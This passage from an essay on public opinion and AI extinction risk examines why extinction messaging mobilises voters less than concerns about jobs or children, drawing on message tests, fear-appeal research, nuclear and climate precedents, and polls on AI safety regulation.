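The researchers also had a stake in the outcome. They set out to mobilise the public, and they come from the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. The think tank's summary, *From catastrophic to concrete*, presents the findings as a strategy for "successful regulatory change". In *Four things I changed my mind on after a year of polling* (Jain, 2026), The Argument's pollster complains that interest groups dominate polling on issues and often word questions in biased ways and hold back unwelcome results.

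The team takes the risk of extinction seriously, and its members say early warnings moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to play it down. But they did have a stake in the other messages. Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes from a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries that June, so a win for extinction would have undercut its strategy. An independent team should repeat the test with more messages. The Engagious focus groups offer some support for the result, since their members backed AI rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

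#### Death, growth and personal experience

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction does badly, and acknowledge that no experiment has tested them on messages about AI.

They first cite terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death cause deep anxiety and that people protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their view of the world. They may therefore dismiss a message like "everyone dies". The theory has a large literature, but the evidence for it is shaky. In 2022 Richard Klein and colleagues reported that 21 laboratories, with about 2,200 participants, had tried and failed to reproduce one of its basic effects. The theory also seems to conflict with the message test. When focus groups discussed harm to children, they repeatedly brought up two teenagers who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. If reminders of death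 put people off, this theme should have done poorly in the test too, unless only the thought of one's own death has that effect.

The second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose some measure of AI's ability starts at 1 and doubles every six months. After a year it reaches 4, and someone who expects it to keep rising by 3 a year would predict 16 after five years. The correct figure is 2^10, or 1,024. This mistake could make rapid self-improvement seem absurd. But disbelief in the speed of AI is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because many people already expect AI to advance quickly. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, the median American thought superintelligence would arrive within five years.

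The third reason, that people engage more with what they can relate to their own lives, has better support. It would explain why jobs and data centres influence voters. But people also respond to harms that don't affect them directly. Messages about children came second even among people without children. In Seismic's survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, but *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), from the polling company Gallup, reported that only 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year. The two surveys covered different populations, but much of the concern about jobs is probably concern for other people's jobs. The common feature of the successful themes may be that anyone can picture how the harm happens.

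If so, fear of extinction rarely becomes a political priority partly because people lack an account of what would cause it. A parent can follow how a lonely teenager's use of a chatbot could end in tragedy, and can see where a rule might prevent it. Someone who hears only that "AI could end humanity" can't see where a rule might help. The message test didn't compare extinction messages that explain the cause with ones that don't, so it can't show whether this explanation is right.

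### Lessons from nuclear war and climate change

People do sometimes mobilise against the threat of extinction, as they did with nuclear war. In November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. President Reagan, who saw it before it aired, wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. Trippenbach and colleagues list it among films that raised the salience of an issue. They think it worked because nuclear destruction was already real to people who knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

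Memory is a plausible reason, but the film also came out when there was already a movement against nuclear weapons. Around a million people had marched in New York in June 1982 for a nuclear freeze, and the House of Representatives had passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, six months before the broadcast. The theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks out sunlight and causes famine worldwide, reached the public only in autumn 1983. Protesters evidently didn't need it, since they already knew how a bomb would kill them and had a simple demand.

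Research on fear appeals, messages that try to persuade people by frightening them, also suggests that people are more likely to act when they are told how. In a 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students booklets about the dangers of tetanus. The more frightening version made students more likely to say they intended to get vaccinated. But only about 3% of students got the injection if their booklet had no practical instructions. When it included a map of the campus health centre and asked them to plan when to go, about 28% got it, whichever version they had read. Students who received the instructions without any frightening material didn't get the injection.

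Larger reviews broadly agree. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people and found that fear appeals had a modest effect on average (0.29 standard deviations), worked better when they told people what they could do, and showed no sign of backfiring in any of the circumstances examined. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues used stricter criteria in 2013, including only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to deal with it. They concluded that a threat changes behaviour only when people feel able to respond. Most of this research concerns health, where an individual can get a vaccine or stop smoking, but individuals have no comparable way to protect themselves from a rogue AI.

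Climate campaigners face a similar problem, because one person's actions make little difference. In 2011 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported that dire messages increased scepticism about global warming among people who strongly believe the world is just, while messages that ended with possible solutions didn't. In a much larger study, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 kinds of message on 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages did the most to increase information sharing on social media, but none of the 11 increased the effort people put into a tedious task that funded tree planting. Fear of a distant, collective danger may therefore draw attention to it without getting people to work harder against it.

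People believe that others can reduce the risk of extinction but doubt that they can do so themselves. Participants in the ranking survey by Coleman and colleagues rated how far various actors could reduce the risk on a scale from 1 to 7. Governments averaged 5.8 and companies 4.9, while ordinary citizens averaged 3.0. Voters who think this way see little they can do except hope that the government is also worried.

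In November 2026, voters could decide directly on limits to data centre construction, and they approved 40 of the 41 measures that Talking Points Memo counted. Angry residents had helped put many such measures on ballots, so the votes don't prove that giving people a way to act makes an issue more salient. But the measures did let people act on a grievance by voting, which an extinction warning on X doesn't.

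### Supporting a rule without knowing the cause

A policy can have broad support even when few people treat the issue as a priority. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. The poll also found that 30% would stop work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% would slow it down.

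Support falls when the policy is more drastic and the question mentions fewer safeguards. In the Politico poll that month, 48% favoured a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know, according to Blaze Media. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, at least 15% of respondents saw that risk but didn't choose a pause. They may doubt that a pause would work or fear that China would carry on.

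People in other countries hold similar views. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 87% of Britons supported a law that would make developers prove their systems safe before release. In a 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, 70% of people thought AI needed regulation. The questions were worded differently, and ControlAI wanted a high number, but the majorities are large enough that some bias would not erase them.

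People can reasonably support these rules without knowing how AI could cause extinction. Few airline passengers can explain metal fatigue, but they still want someone independent to inspect the wings. A safety standard leaves the question of cause to people better able to answer it. It may also help with several dangers at once, so a voter who fears terrorists and one who fears runaway machines can support the same inspection. People who distrust AI companies, as most Americans do, can also want someone else to check the companies' work without having a theory of misalignment.

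Survey respondents can also support standards "even if it slows down AI development" without giving up anything in particular. They might hesitate if the standards meant a delayed cancer drug or a smaller pension, and politicians know this. Trippenbach and colleagues, drawing on political science research, point out that lobbying and institutions mostly decide policy on issues with low salience. A rule with 86% support can fail if hardly anyone will change their vote over it.

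An explanation of how AI could cause extinction becomes more useful once people have to choose between rules. Someone worried about AI-designed viruses might want checks on laboratories and on who can use the most capable models. Someone worried about loss of control might want limits on AI systems that build their successors, even if the company never releases those systems. A ban on a local data centre does little about either risk, particularly if, as some analysts told The Free Press Journal, the project moves to another state.

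Trippenbach and colleagues hope that familiar concerns can still lead to broader protection. Outrage over chatbots and suicide, for example, could produce mandatory testing, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. They admit that the outrage could also lead only to age limits for chatbots. Legislators who only want to protect children have no reason to write a testing law that covers self-improving AI, so someone involved has to know why it should.

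### Anxiety and life plans

Even if extinction risk rarely changes how people vote, it might affect how they feel and what they plan. Researchers have measured very little of this. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, most Americans said they worried little or not at all about AI from day to day, which suggests that severe distress is uncommon. Jawaher Alkhalifah and colleagues reported widespread existential anxiety about AI, including fear of death and of a meaningless life, in a 2024 study of 300 people. But they surveyed people only once and had no comparison group, so the study can't show that AI caused these feelings.

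Some people have changed their plans. Alice Blair, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Forbes in 2025 that she had taken leave partly because she feared AI might kill her before she could graduate, and she went to work for the Center for AI Safety. Nate Soares told The Atlantic that he had stopped saving for retirement. Both work on AI risk, so their choices are weak evidence of how other people who expect extinction behave.

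Better evidence about fear of AI extinction could come from a survey like the one Caroline Hickman and colleagues published on climate change in 2021. They surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 45% said that their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives, and 39% were hesitant to have children. No comparable survey appears to exist for AI extinction. It would need separate questions about extinction and employment, because young people have a more immediate reason to be anxious about AI. In Seismic's five-country survey, 60% of students feared that they would struggle to find work.
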